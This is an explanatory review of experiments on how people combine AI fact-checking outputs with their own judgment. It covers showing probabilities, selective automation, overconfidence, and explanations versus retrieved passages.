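People gain more from seeing the exact number where the curve bends more sharply. In the middle the curve is nearly straight, with accuracy of 62% at a probability of 50%, 64% at 57% and 67% at 65%, so averaging over that stretch loses very little. The July data therefore also predicted that the AI's probability would be almost useless to people who judged only the statements the AI was unsure about.

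### Five policies put to the test

Before the second experiment in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) registered the policies they would test. In September, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order.

| Policy | Predicted from July | Result in September |
|---|---|---|
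| People judge everything, exact probability shown | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything, three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge everything, probability hidden | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Selective automation, exact probability shown for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Selective automation, probability hidden for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Full automation, with the AI deciding everything, would score 73.3%. Even when the AI's probability was hidden, people still saw the share of statements that were true, which was 65% in the full collection and 57% among those left for people under selective automation.

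Showing the exact probability raised accuracy by 3.5 points when people judged all the statements (p < .001). The gain was only 0.2 points when they judged just the uncertain ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .44). That p-value implies that the data are also compatible with a true gain of up to about 0.7 points.

Some of the drop is dilution, because people judged fewer than half of the statements under selective automation. But if the number had helped as much on those statements as it did across the collection, the gain would still have been about 1.6 points. A breakdown by the AI's probability explains the rest:

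| AI's probability | People, probability hidden | People, three-level signal | Following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% (average 24%) | 61% | 73% | 76% |
| 40% to 68% (average 57%) | 64% | About 64% | About 57% |
| Above 68% (average 81%) | 74% | 78% | 81% |

The "about 64%" is calculated from the policy's overall score. The signal helped most on statements that were probably false. People without it were right on only 61% of these, perhaps partly because they knew that most statements in the collection were true. The signal helped somewhat on statements that were probably true and not at all on those in between. Selective automation gives the AI nearly all the statements on which its probability helps people, and the AI judges these more accurately than people do even when they can see the probability.

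The three-level signal did as well as the exact probability (p = .724), so a designer who worries that people will misread "63%" could simplify it without a detectable loss. However, the experiment displayed the three levels as probabilities (24%, 57% and 81%), so it didn't test how people would respond to words such as "likely true" or colours such as a green light. In an analysis of only the first policy each person saw, the three-level signal scored 74.3% and the exact probability 72.1%, but with a fifth of the data the gap is not reliable.

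Selective automation with the probability shown beat full automation by 1.6 points (p < .001), so people contributed something the AI lacked, a modest case of complementarity. This result used one person's answer on each uncertain statement, whereas Jain and colleagues got the most from people by taking majority votes. If five people were each right 64% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 75% of the time. Because this policy sends nearly half of the statements to people, majority votes would add about five points to overall accuracy. Shared mistakes would shrink this gain, and the experiment did not test votes.

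### Too much faith in their own searches

People can give an AI's probability too little weight because they doubt the AI or because they are too sure of themselves. Both causes lead to the same answers on many statements, but they need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is won't do much for those who already believe it but trust their own hasty search even more.

The participants were overconfident. Of the statements they rated as certainly false in July, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false.

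To separate the two biases, the researchers first estimated how good people's own information was by checking how often reports at each level were right among people who hadn't seen the AI's probability. They then compared these reports with the answers of people who had seen the probability, on statements that the AI scored similarly, and adjusted for differences in effort. The comparison shows how far people moved in response to each source, and Bayes' rule gives how far they should have moved.

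A simpler version of the analysis puts a weight on each source. Suppose half of all statements are true, the AI gives one of them 80%, and the checker's own search favours "false" by three to one. Under Bayes' rule, if the two sources are independent, the odds of "true" are 4 × 1/3, which gives a probability of 57%. Weights enter this calculation as powers:

odds = 4^b × (1/3)^c

Here b is the weight on the AI and c is the weight on the checker's own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimated both for their participants and compared them with the weights from their earlier study of professional radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023). The last column applies the weights to the invented statement.

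| | Weight on the AI (b) | Weight on own information (c) | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 57% |
| Online fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 34% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 36% |

Both groups would wrongly overrule the AI here. The fact-checkers would do so because they greatly overestimate the strength of their own evidence, and the radiologists because they largely disregard the AI, even though they judge the strength of their own evidence about correctly.

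In the full analysis, removing the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 points. Making them respond properly to the AI without correcting their overconfidence would add only 0.1 points, and perfect Bayesian reasoning would add 2.2. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they assumed that everyone combines information by the same rule. Even if the exact figures are off, the gap is wide enough that overconfidence is probably a larger problem than how fact-checkers respond to the AI.

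The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do and be more suspicious of outside advice. But reading medical images differs from checking Wikipedia facts in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether professional experience explains the difference.

One way to try to correct under-reliance is to exaggerate the AI's probability. The researchers calculated what would happen if the screen showed 100% whenever the true figure was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was at most 32%. If people took these numbers at face value, accuracy would reach 74.7%. Once they learned what "100%" really meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for showing the true probabilities, because the exaggeration would then only hide the differences between 75% and 100%. With feedback after every statement, people might learn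 what the numbers meant quite quickly.

### Combining the two answers by formula

A designer could also combine the information with a formula instead of asking people to do it. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted whether a statement was true from the AI's probability and the person's own reported probability. The model was right 75.3% of the time.

People who saw the same AI probability and judged everything themselves scored 73.3% across the two experiments. So at least 7.7% of their errors came from combining the information badly: (75.32 − 73.26) / (100 − 73.26) = 0.077.

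But the model hardly improved on the 74.9% from selective automation, which needs no formula and, on most statements, no human answer. Adding the person's report to the AI's probability made no detectable difference where the AI was confident, and where it was unsure, the person's verdict was already about as good as the formula's.

The people whose reports went into the formula had already seen the AI's probability. A human-first workflow would collect their answers before showing it, and those answers might contain more independent information. The gain is probably small, though, because the formula includes the AI's probability and can largely account for how far it moved each person. It can't make up for any searching that people skipped because the AI seemed sure.

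### How much searching the number replaces

People searched less when the AI was sure. In July they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the screen showed 100% than when it showed 50%. The number may not have caused all of that difference, because statements that are easy for the AI may also be quicker for people to check.

The September experiment avoids this problem by comparing people who did and didn't see the probability. Agarwal and colleagues say that showing it lowered their effort measures by 9% to 11%. Their published figures show drops of 9% in the use of outside sources and 11% in clicks on the Google link, but time fell by about 8%, from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds. The drop in time came mostly from confident predictions. People spent 7.0 seconds less on statements the AI gave a probability above 75%, 4.4 seconds less on those below 25%, and only one second less on those in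 between.

The evidence on time is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. In the analysis limited to the first policy each person saw, average time was practically the same with and without the probability. That comparison is too imprecise to contradict the main result, but it doesn't support that result either.

Less effort lowers accuracy only if it leaves people with worse information. On statements where the AI's probability was below 25%, the verdict supported by people's own information was right 2.7 percentage points less often when they could see that probability. Across all statements, the loss was 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. People therefore saved effort mostly where the AI had already done the checking, which is why the curve stayed convex even though effort fell.

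### Where the predictions missed

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the average probability the screen conveys. If the screen shows 70%, people should be equally accurate whether the AI gives every statement 70% or gives half of them 50% and half 90%. Under this assumption, a curve measured in July, with exact probabilities on the screen, can be used to predict the results of policies that hide or blur them.

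The assumption clearly fails in an extreme case. Suppose people know exactly what the AI knows. If the AI gives every statement a probability of 50%, people can only guess, so they are right about 50% of the time. If it gives half of the statements 0% and the other half 100%, people are always right, even without seeing its probability. The average probability is 50% in both cases, but people's accuracy is very different.

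The participants' knowledge overlapped with the AI's much less than this. The correlation between the AI's probabilities and those of people who hadn't seen them was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Still, people found the statements the AI was sure about somewhat easier than the rest. This probably explains why people without the AI's probability scored 68.9% in September, when the July curve predicted 67.3% (p = .022).

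The researchers call the violation small. At 1.6 points, it is small relative to an accuracy of 69% but large relative to the benefit of showing the probability, which was estimated at 6.2 points from the July data and 3.5 from the test. The violation accounts for part of the gap between those estimates. The rest arose because people who saw the exact probability scored 1.2 points lower in September than in July. They also worked faster in September, perhaps because the task was longer. Overall, the September results differed from the July predictions by more than chance would easily explain (p = .010).

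The results supported the predictions that matter most to a designer. The predicted order of the policies was correct, apart from the negligible difference between the exact probability and the three-level signal, and both forms of selective automation came within 0.2 points of their predicted accuracy. The case for showing the exact number also holds under the weaker assumption that more information about the AI's probability never makes people less accurate, even if their accuracy depends on more than the average.

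### The same people with a stronger AI

GPT-4o without internet access was a much weaker fact-checker than the models of 2026. In the August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues obtained probabilities for 5,000 of the statements from GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier OpenAI model in mid-2026, and combined them with the July 2024 curve. The two middle columns are predictions, because nobody judged statements with Sol's help.

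| AI | AI alone | People judge everything, exact probability shown | Selective automation, exact probability shown for the rest | Share of statements left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web search | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people add 2.3 points to what the AI achieves alone. With Sol and web search, they add 0.4 points, although they still judge about one statement in seven. Most of those statements have probabilities near 33% or 69%, the two ends of the range, and a person is barely better than the AI there.

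Requiring a person to make every final decision now noticeably hurts performance. With GPT-4o, people who see the AI's probability and judge every claim slightly outperform the AI alone. With Sol and web search, they are predicted to score 3.4 points lower than the AI alone, because they would continue to overrule confident AI verdicts that are usually right.

Even the 0.4 points may overestimate how well people do, because the calculation assumes that people who see 57% from Sol do as well as people who saw 57% from GPT-4o. GPT-4o could be unsure about a fact that anyone could find with a quick search, but if Sol has searched the web and is still unsure, the statement is probably hard for a person with Google too.

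Sol's accuracy is also uncertain. The researchers asked it to state a probability, and it tended to give round numbers, which lose information. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 73.3% to 67.5% when they questioned it the same way. When they checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand, they blamed 12 on a wrong or ambiguous label in FEVEROUS. If that proportion held for all its errors, Sol would have been wrong on about 5% of the statements instead of 14%. Twenty cases are too few for a firm estimate, but faulty labels clearly limit how well FEVEROUS can be used to measure the advantage people still have over such a model.

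### Studies in which a weaker or hidden signal helped

In his 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people can do better with a less accurate AI because it keeps them attentive. He studied recruitment rather than fact-checking, hiring 181 professional recruiters to pick job applicants by their mathematical ability, which he knew from an international skills test. Some recruiters had no AI. The others got AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and were told what accuracy to expect.

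Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with 19 seconds for those with the 85% AI. They also scored higher on a ten-point measure that accounted for their confidence in each decision, at about 7.4 against 7.2, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = .06, or .05 with more control variables). On average, recruiters with the 75% AI made the right decision about 75.4% of the time and those with the 85% AI about 74.4%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .52).

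Recruiters with no AI spent 20 seconds on each application, hardly more than those with the 85% AI. Most of the gap between the two AI groups came from the extra time recruiters spent when they had the 75% AI. The title, though, suggests that the better AI made recruiters careless.

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply followed the better AI, about ten percentage points more than they managed. He thinks they relied on it too little. He also notes that the instructions praised the better AI more warmly and said it made "a few" mistakes where the other made "some", so we can't tell whether recruiters responded to the AI's accuracy or to the wording. Collins expects the finding about time to replicate but not the one about accuracy. The experiment also varied the AI's quality rather than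 how much of a good AI's output people saw, so it provides only indirect evidence for blurring a probability.

The radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues is a better comparison, because it varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions. On average, seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, and in some cases the radiologists were more accurate without them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. If a radiologist's reading and an AI's prediction are both based on the same shadow in an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were based on different features. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

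Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and model how its effects depend on the overlap between what the person and the AI know. In the fact-checking experiment the overlap was small, partly because people could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, so treating the AI's judgment as independent of their own did little harm. The overlap would be larger if an AI read the same search results as the person, and a curve measured with GPT-4o might then be a poor guide to whether to show that AI's probability.

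Simplifying the signal can also help when people know nothing that the AI doesn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), whose study Agarwal and colleagues discuss, found that in this situation a two-level signal, in effect a bare verdict, led to better decisions than the exact probability. In the July fact-checking data, a two-level signal would also be best for making people agree with the AI, with one level for probabilities up to 52% and the other for 53% and above. The exact probability was still better for accuracy, because people who see 55% instead of just "true" know to rely on their own search.

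In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested two ways to improve AI-assisted judgment. People could learn to combine probabilities properly, which he called hard, or developers could train an AI to focus on information that people aren't already using, even if this made the AI less accurate on its own.

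## Retrieved passages against explanations that state a verdict

Agarwal and colleagues gave people a probability and left them to find the evidence. An AI that has already searched can show people the passages it found, or write a short argument from them that ends in a verdict. The argument is much quicker to read. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of what people lose by reading the argument instead of the passages. They used explanations that ChatGPT wrote in July and August 2023.

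### Five ways to check a Wikipedia claim

The 200 claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection of statements that online workers wrote from Wikipedia to fool other people about whether they were true. Half of the claims were true, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

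The researchers recruited 80 people on Prolific and assigned 16 to each of five displays. Each person judged 20 claims and was told not to look them up online. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs a search model ranked most relevant, averaging 188 words each. The third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT that stated whether the claim was true. The fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw the ten paragraphs and the single explanation.

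ChatGPT read the same ten paragraphs before it wrote anything, which raised the accuracy of its single explanations from 59.5% to 78.0%.

| Shown with the claim | People's accuracy where ChatGPT was right | People's accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | All claims | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 59% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% | 2.5 |
| One explanation with its verdict | 87% | 35% | 74% | 1.0 |
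| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | About 69% | – |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% | About 77% | 2.7 |

The two figures marked "about" come from weighting the first two columns by ChatGPT's accuracy, which reproduces the other totals to within two points.

On average, the passages and the explanation helped people equally, but those who read the explanation took 60% less time. None of the groups was more accurate than ChatGPT alone.

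When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation scored 14 points lower than people with no help and 19 points lower than people with the passages. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so the wrong ones don't seem to have made them suspicious. When asked why they had followed a verdict, they often said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic.

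Each participant saw four or five wrong explanations on average, so each figure in the second column is based on only about 70 judgments. Si and colleagues call the 14-point drop significant but give no test for it, and a two-sided test on their published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about .10. The evidence for the 19-point gap with the passages is stronger, with a p-value of about .03. The Google DeepMind experiment is better evidence of over-reliance because it collected far more ratings per display.

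The break-even formula gives 19 / (19 + 8), so the explanation should do better than the passages when the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right somewhat more often than that, which is why the explanation did very slightly better.

### The label and the argument arrive together

The researchers assigned different people to each display, so the experiment can show that one display works better than another, but not which part of it is responsible. The passages and the explanation differ in length (up to about 1,900 words against one paragraph), in whether people can read the source for themselves, and in whether they contain an argument and a verdict. ChatGPT's explanation of the Neptune claim, for example, begins with the verdict that the claim is true and then gives reasons. Nobody saw the word "true" or "false" alone, or a one-sided argument with the verdict removed,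 so the harm on ChatGPT's errors could have come from the verdict, the text around it, or both.

People who saw both the passages and an explanation were right on 43% of ChatGPT's errors, compared with 54% for those who saw the passages alone. If that gap is real, having the source on the screen does not fully protect people from a wrong explanation. But the gap could be due to chance, and people still saw the label and the argument together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Adding passages to an explanation raised accuracy on these errors from 35% to 43%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .15). The results therefore do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that adding passages significantly reduces over-reliance.

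Other experiments have separated the effect of an AI's explanation from that of its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that on general-knowledge questions, adding an explanation to a language model's answer made people agree with the answer more often, whether it was right or wrong.

The effect differs in some other tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation (in words or as a heatmap over the puzzle). Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate (48.8%).

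Explanations made much more difference on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues gave 20 people ChatGPT-5's bare answers to ten questions and another 20 its answers with explanations. The AI was right on six of the ten. When it was right, people chose its answer 62.5% of the time with bare answers and 89.2% of the time with explanations. When it was wrong, they found the correct answer 27.5% of the time with bare answers and 47.5% of the time with explanations. So the explanations helped people catch errors, whereas they seem to have done the opposite with the Wikipedia claims.

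One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument, whereas a reader who doesn't know how many moons Neptune has can't tell whether an explanation gives the right number. Fact-checking would need its own experiment that varied the label and the argument separately, with enough people in each group. The Google DeepMind study included a verdict on its own, but its verdict displays had effects too similar to settle the question.

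### Arguments for both sides from one model

Showing explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance. When ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, people who saw both sides were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw only the single explanation (p = .009). When it was right, those who saw both sides were right less often (73% compared with 87%, p = .008). Both p-values appear to be one-sided, but the results would still be significant at the 5% level if the p-values were doubled.

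As with the opposed fact-checks at Google DeepMind, people had no single answer to copy. In 42% of their written reasons for their judgments, participants said they had compared the strength of the two arguments. In another 27%, they had noticed that both explanations led to the same answer.

ChatGPT's weak arguments for false positions helped that second group. Its case against the Neptune claim counted proposals for future missions as visits and treated the planet's 14 known moons as contradicting "more than 13". Sometimes ChatGPT argued for the same verdict twice despite the instruction, which showed people which verdict it favored. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so readers would lose a useful clue.

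People shown both explanations lost accuracy where ChatGPT was right because one of the two always supports a false conclusion, whereas the single explanation did so on only 22% of the claims. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT's explanation in favour repeated that he ranks third, and its explanation against correctly ranked him fifth. Both sounded plausible, and people who had neither the passages nor any knowledge of baseball had little basis for choosing between them.

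The break-even accuracy here is 21 / (21 + 14), or 60%. Above that, people do better on average with one explanation than with arguments for both sides. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so people who saw both sides scored about six points lower overall. They also did no better than people who saw the passages, who scored 79% where ChatGPT was right and 54% where it was wrong.

In the Google DeepMind experiment, two opposed fact-checks gave no benefit over having no AI help, but in this one, people who saw both explanations did better than unassisted people on both kinds of claim. The unassisted groups probably explain the difference. Si and colleagues discouraged searching, so their unassisted participants were mostly guessing, while the raters at Google DeepMind had a search engine, which may help at least as much as reading two opposed arguments.

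Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had people judge an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam while the AI's answer stayed on the screen. Each group had 25 people, and each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. One group read an argument that the answer was correct, and another read arguments for and against it.

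With the one-sided argument, people accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers and 74.0% of the right ones. With both sides, they accepted 46.9% and 67.7%. This is the same trade-off as in fact-checking, with a break-even accuracy of about 64%. The results suggest that a counterargument can reduce over-reliance even when people know which answer the AI chose. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so an 11-point difference could be due to chance.

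Two-sided arguments might be more useful if they came from a stronger model and each side rebutted the other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, with three turns each. People chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In a separate group, people questioned a single AI advocate, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

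This doesn't show that debate beats an ordinary explanation. The researchers assigned the single advocate to the true and false statements in turn, so it was right about half the time, far less often than a fact-checking AI would be. The people who read debates also started with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve. The published percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and at that size the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. Even after the debate, people answered fewer than three in five two-option questions correctly.

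An AI could also explain why it is unsure instead of arguing for either side. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested this approach in fact-checking.

### The whole article, three paragraphs or a justification

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared passages with explanations in a related task. Participants judged whether facts that an AI had extracted from an article were correct according to that article, rather than judging free-standing claims.

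The researchers, from Australia's national science agency, used three news articles about protecting threatened animals. For each article, the AI (GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model) filled in five fields: where the study took place, what technology it used, what threatens the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. All 15 answers were correct, so the researchers also had it produce plausible wrong ones. For an article on the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct main finding was that feeding predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The wrong version was that feeding raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%.

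The researchers recruited 162 people on Prolific and divided them into three groups of 54. One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the field and the AI's answer. The third saw an explanation written by the same model. Everyone marked each answer with a tick or a cross. On average, 30% of the answers people saw were wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgments | All answers accepted | Seconds per answer |
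|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | About 91% | About 74% | 85.7% | 71.5% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | About 84% | About 81% | 83.1% | 64.7% | 33.0 |
| Explanation | About 98% | About 40% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 25.4 |

Irons and colleagues give the rejection rates for wrong answers only in a chart, so the first two columns here are calculated from the published averages. Accuracy counts the right answers people accepted and the wrong ones they rejected. Acceptance counts the right answers they accepted and the wrong ones they accepted. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers:

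accuracy − acceptance = (1 − q)·(2w − 1)

As before, q is the AI's accuracy (0.7 here) and w is people's accuracy when the AI is wrong. For the explanation group, 0.808 − 0.865 = 0.3·(2w − 1), so w ≈ 0.40.

People with the explanation missed about three in five errors, while people with the whole article missed about one in four. The explanation group was significantly worse at detecting errors than each of the other two groups (p < .001). But the three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = .08), because the explanation group accepted almost every right answer. They did not differ in confidence either.

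People shown explanations accepted 15 percentage points more of the AI's answers than people who had the whole article, and people shown passages accepted about 7 points fewer (p = .011). Accepting about 70% of the answers does not by itself mean that people accepted the right ones. The group with the whole article accepted close to 70%, but they accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones.

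The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that had supplied the answers. People who read them rated their trust in it at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people with the article and 4.3 for people with passages. They trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much harm a genuine checker's explanations would do. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or incorrect. In fact, they had instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. The model sometimes flagged a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. A genuine checker would presumably have flagged more of them. Participants also had a fairly good reason to accept an answer that a second AI seemed to have confirmed,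 given what they had been told.

These figures give a break-even accuracy of about 74% between passages and explanations. The same calculation gave 70% for the Wikipedia claims and 74% for the low-confidence items in the Google DeepMind experiment, where quoted passages were the only display to raise average accuracy significantly. The close agreement must be partly luck, because each estimate could easily be off by ten points and the tasks differ. But in all three experiments, the AI had to be right roughly three quarters of the time before people did better with its explanations than with the passages.

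### When the passages don't settle the question

People with passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people who had the whole article. Out of 100 answers overall, they wrongly rejected about 11 instead of 6 and wrongly accepted about 6 instead of 8. The extra wrong rejections, a form of under-reliance, cancelled out the benefit of catching more errors.

Irons and colleagues speculate that people tend to reject an answer when the passages don't contain enough to confirm it. The capercaillie article shows how this could happen. The correct answer on threats listed predators such as pine martens, changes in spring weather caused by the climate, and the loss of eggs and chicks. If the three paragraphs mention only the predators, someone who can't see the rest of the article may well conclude that the AI made up the part about the weather.

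An exploratory analysis offers some support for this. For short answers, such as the location of the study, people with passages and people with the article accepted the AI's answers at similar rates. For lists and summaries, where the evidence is more likely to be scattered across an article, the passage group accepted significantly fewer (p = .02). If reading passages made people more suspicious in general, we would expect them to reject more of the short answers too. A direct test, which the researchers did not report, would compare rejection rates when the passages contained everything needed to confirm the answer and when they did not.

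Si and colleagues found that their ten retrieved paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. On the rest, people who had any kind of help were less accurate, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%. These claims may have been harder in other ways, so missing evidence may not explain the whole drop.

People sometimes judge a claim true even when evidence for it is missing. One participant, who had both the passages and an explanation, was checking the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times. The participant found only a couple of tours in the passages but still judged the claim true, although ChatGPT's explanation correctly stated that the evidence did not support it. How people judge a claim that the evidence doesn't settle may depend on what they expect before reading and which mistake seems worse to them.

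Rejecting a right answer may also be a sensible precaution. If a rejected answer goes to someone who reads the whole article, the mistake takes up a little of that person's time, while a wrongly accepted answer stays in the dataset. If rejection deletes the answer, the mistake is more serious. With only a tick and a cross, people could not say that the passages weren't enough. A third button that opened the full article would let them read it only when they needed to. Irons and colleagues propose combining several kinds of supporting information but did not test a display that did so.

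### Results from an obsolete model

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the 2023 explanations, is obsolete. OpenAI plans to shut down the last models in that family on October 23, 2026, according to its *Deprecations*. The model's 78% accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of current AI fact-checkers. Explanations from an AI well above the break-even level would look better on average than they did in 2023.

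Irons and colleagues replicated three of the earlier findings with a newer model and a different task. People judged faster with an explanation than with passages, their average accuracy was about the same, and they caught far fewer of the AI's errors. Explanations saved 23% of the time instead of the earlier 60%, probably because the passage group had three paragraphs to read instead of ten. No group worked without a source or explanation, so the newer experiment can't show how much worse people did than they would have with no help. It also didn't test two-sided explanations, so the evidence on their benefits and drawbacks in fact-checking still comes largely from the 2023 study and the Google DeepMind experiment.

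A better model may also make its remaining errors harder to catch. When people in the 2023 experiment correctly overruled a wrong explanation, 41% of the reasons they gave were that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes was false, then gave details that confirmed it. If a model never contradicted itself and people caught only the errors they had spotted for other reasons, their accuracy on its mistakes would fall from 35% to about 21%, and the break-even accuracy would rise from 70% to about 80%.

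## Adding evidence and reasons to a verdict that is always shown

Si and colleagues gave different groups passages, an explanation or both. In *Show me the evidence*, researchers at the University of Copenhagen varied only the explanation. All participants saw the AI's verdict and a confidence score, and could open the documents the AI had read. The experiment therefore tests what an explanation adds when people already have the verdict, the confidence score and the evidence.

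### Eight claims, half of them misjudged

The researchers recruited 208 people on Prolific and randomly divided them into three groups of 69 or 70. Each person assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites such as Snopes and Full Fact. For each claim, the researchers used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, to produce a verdict from two short web documents. Participants could open each document by clicking a box on the same screen. After five minutes, the documents and the explanation disappeared, and participants had to decide.

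One group read reasons for the verdict. For the claim that a scone can equal a third of a person's recommended daily calories, the reasons included a survey in which the largest scone provided 38% of a woman's daily intake. A second group read reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt. These listed phrases that agreed or clashed, and whether each made the AI more or less certain. The control group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and confidence score.

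The researchers picked claims so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four, and in each set of four its confidence score was above 50% on two claims and below 50% on the other two. As a result, participants could not use the score to judge whether a verdict was right. The experiment can show whether people respond to a confidence score, but not whether a well-calibrated one helps them.

In the first pilot sessions, people had to say whether each claim was true or false, and they often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore changed the choice to "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research". This drew attention back to the AI, but the experiment has no true-or-false accuracy to compare with the results in earlier sections. Someone who chose "Do more research" may have spotted an error or just been unsure.

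### The explanations changed reading more than decisions

| Explanation | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | Difference | People who opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (verdict and score repeated) | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points | 57% |
| Reasons for certainty or doubt | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points | 55% |

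The difference between the first two columns is the closest measure of accuracy here. It would be zero for people who couldn't tell right predictions from wrong ones and 100 for people who always could. It barely varied between the groups. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's predictions (p = .164), and its effect did not depend significantly on whether the AI was right (p = .909).

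The researchers conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause over-reliance when people have access to the evidence. The results fit that conclusion but don't rule out moderate harm. People who read reasons for the verdict relied on wrong predictions 4 points more often than the control group did. If we treat every decision as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points less often to 12 points more often. Si and colleagues estimated that adding an explanation to passages lowered accuracy on the AI's errors by 11 points, which is just inside that range.

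Some of the errors were also easy to find. For example, the AI rated the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics as true, with 73% confidence. One of the two documents contained the words "not all tea bags", and both came from companies advertising plastic-free tea bags. Anyone who read them carefully could see that the verdict was wrong. Evidence might offer less protection when the documents are long or the error depends on specialist knowledge.

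People responded to the confidence score, using 62.6% of the predictions with high scores and 46.5% of those with low scores. The gap was 20.7 points in the control group and 12.2 points in the group that read reasons for certainty or doubt, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Part of the overall gap may come from the claims themselves, since only four had high scores and four had low ones.

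On a seven-point scale of usefulness, people rated the reasons for the verdict 5.1 and the reasons for certainty or doubt 5.0. The control group, which saw the verdict and score repeated, rated the repetition 4.7. Only the reasons for the verdict were rated significantly higher than the repetition. All three groups were about equally confident in their own decisions.

### Documents one click away

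Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by contrast, people clicked on at least one source link only 22% to 28% of the time.

The Copenhagen researchers think people read more because the documents were on the same page and the explanations referred to them directly. The task probably mattered too, because people were paid to check the AI and were told to consider only the information provided, so they couldn't turn to a search engine. The experiments are too different for a comparison to show how much of the gap comes from putting the documents on the page.

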